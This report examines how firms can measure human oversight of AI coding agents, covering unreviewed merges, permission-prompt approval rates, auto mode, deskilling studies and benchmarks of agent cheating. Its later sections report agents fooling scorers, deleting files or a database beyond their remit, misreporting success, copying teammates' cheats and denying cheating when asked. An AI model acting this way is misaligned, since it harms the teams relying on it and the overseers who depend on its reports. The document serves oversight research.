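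Approvals without comment could mean that nobody looked closely, the code was good, or the author and reviewer had already talked it through. More comments don't necessarily mean better review. In two projects with heavy AI use, Li and colleagues found that comments per pull request rose about fourfold while the size of changes stayed stable. They estimate that bots accounted for 15–20% of the increase. Their count includes general discussion but leaves out comments on specific lines, where reviewers often point out faults. The study of expert developers found that reviewers can also raise more minor issues without finding more of the serious ones.

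Merges without review are easier to interpret, since a reviewer can't catch an error in a change they never saw. They are also common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large set of public GitHub data received no review. Some of these may have been documentation fixes or changes in projects with only one maintainer, so a firm should count unreviewed merges separately for risky parts of the system.

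A code change recorded as reviewed may not have been reviewed by a person. Duma and colleagues found that AI agents did most of the reviewing of AI-generated pull requests. When people took part, they were often instructing the agent rather than independently assessing the change. A dashboard that counts "reviewed" changes would include these cases, so a firm that wants to measure human oversight needs to count approvals by people who examined the finished change.

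An author who can't explain their own change is a warning sign that review tools rarely record. In the learning trial, people who had AI write everything scored poorly on a quiz afterwards. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3% of practitioners said unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. But a good author may explain a change badly, especially in a second language, or forget its details after a month, so reviewers can get a fairer answer by asking what the code will do with a particular input and then running it.

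### How people supervise agents

Agents also produce records of how people supervise them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. The experiment with planted commands is more informative because the researchers knew the right answer.

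Users are more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans are easier to judge than a long series of commands, and users see fewer plans than commands. But users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure safety either.

The approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several plans have used auto mode by default, so approval rates from before and after that date cover different kinds of prompts.

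#### More automatic approval, more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how this supervision changes as people gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share exceeds 40% among users with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between one instruction and the next.

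People disagree about what this means:

- Anthropic thinks experienced users stop reviewing each action and instead let Claude run, stepping in when necessary, as reprinted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. On this reading, they still supervise the agent, but in a different way.
- The Decoder emphasizes how small the rise in interruptions is, and concludes that experienced users give Claude more freedom without intervening much more often.
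- Some of the change may have little to do with trust. Anthropic acknowledges, in the text reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code's default settings required manual approval. Users may simply have changed the settings to suit their preferences once they knew the product.

Interruptions could also increase even if people object no more often than before, because users who switch from manual to automatic approval can no longer object to an action by refusing permission and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction, and people who distrust the agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

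These figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments. To find out, Anthropic would need to measure the share of harmful actions that users stop, with and without automatic approval. It has published one related comparison, of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that approving every step isn't necessarily safer, although users chose their own mode and flagged sessions aren't typical.

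#### Longer unattended runs

The same study found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top 0.1% of turns, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of it.

Longer runs give an agent more time to build on an early mistake before anyone notices. But runs can also get longer because tasks are larger, tests are slower or the product is more reliable. Duration is also a poor measure of danger, since one agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. A firm would learn more by recording which systems an unattended agent could change and whether anyone checked its work afterwards.

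### Loss of skill

People may also become worse at catching mistakes because they get less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths in the bowel while a doctor examines it. In a 2025 Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues compared experienced doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

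*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% (interval 25.3% to 31.6%) to 22.1% (19.0% to 25.3%), or about six fewer patients in every 100. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed, or other things may have changed at the clinics.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more:

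| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after AI. Six doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same. But the adjusted interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

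The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of a developer who uses an agent every day and loses access during an outage, when there is no time to regain the skill.

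#### Testing people without AI

A firm can check for lost skill by occasionally asking people to work without AI. The task should resemble a situation in which they would need the skill. For example, developers could try to find the cause of a past failure in their team's code within an hour. Writing a routine function by hand would be a less useful test, because few developers will need to do that in an emergency.

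Testing a small group gives only a rough estimate. If 16 of 20 developers find the cause one year and 12 of 20 the next, the drop is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 48 points to a gain of about 8. Testing the same people both years on equally difficult tasks would make the comparison more precise. Some may refuse, as developers in METR's second trial did, so a firm should keep the tests short and make clear that it won't use the results to judge individuals.

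Slower work by hand may be acceptable if an agent will always be available and people can still tell when its answer is wrong. The firm should worry more if people also catch fewer seeded errors.

### How much checking a model needs

How often people need to catch a problem depends on the model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, including by fooling the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they shouldn't cross. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

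Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. The table shows how often some of them cheated, and how many cheats would get past reviewers who catch 80%, if the same rates applied to a firm's own work:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheats missed per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 28 |
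| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 102 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 126 |

Equally careful reviewers would miss almost 80 times as many cheats with the worst model as with the best. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, so an organization can't judge a model by its supplier alone. Small differences between models mean little, though, because the estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

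The rates in the table may differ greatly from those a firm would see. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Instructions can also change the rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of the models cheat more.

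Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated when they had no teammates' work to copy and knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The share was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and still 34% among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. A firm that runs agents in teams should therefore remove rejected cheats from the records that other agents can read.

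Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A safer model could also lead people to check less. Suppose a firm switches from a model that cheats in 8% of runs to one that cheats in 4%. If its reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, missed cheats rise from 16 to 20 per 1,000 runs. A firm should therefore repeat its seeded-error tests after changing models, even if the new model is better.

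### Which signs have been shown to predict harm

The best-supported signs in ordinary records are the share of changes that people review and how actively reviewers take part. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites a 2016 study by McIntosh and colleagues that found both were associated with software quality after release. That study predates coding agents, and the association doesn't prove that the reviews improved quality. No sign seems to have been shown to predict incidents in teams that use agents.

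In rough order of strength, the evidence is:

| Sign | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More merges without review, less participation by reviewers | Associated with quality after release, before coding agents |
| Lower catch rate on seeded errors | Measures missed errors directly, but its link to later incidents is untested |
| More complex changes | Led developers to accept more wrong revisions in an experiment |
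| More permission prompts per session | People refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session |
| Worse performance without AI | Mixed results, from medicine |
| Less review time per line, more approvals without comment, near-universal approval of prompts, longer unattended runs, authors who can't explain changes | Plausible only |

The catch rate is the best direct measure of whether people catch the AI's mistakes, but it ranks second because nobody has tested whether it predicts incidents. Approvals without comment might rank higher, since they can be a sign of low participation, but only if reviewers aren't commenting elsewhere.

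A firm can test plausible warning signs against its own history. Suppose reviewers approved 200 of its last 1,000 changes without comment, and 14 of those (7%) later failed, compared with 32 of the other 800 (4%). The gap of 3 percentage points could be chance, because its interval runs from about −1 to +7. With four times as many changes and the same failure rates, the interval would be about 1 to 5 points, which would be reasonable evidence that changes approved without comment are riskier.

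As with comparisons of AI and human code, the firm should compare only changes it had graded as equally risky. Otherwise, silent approvals could look safe just because reviewers give them mostly to easy changes.
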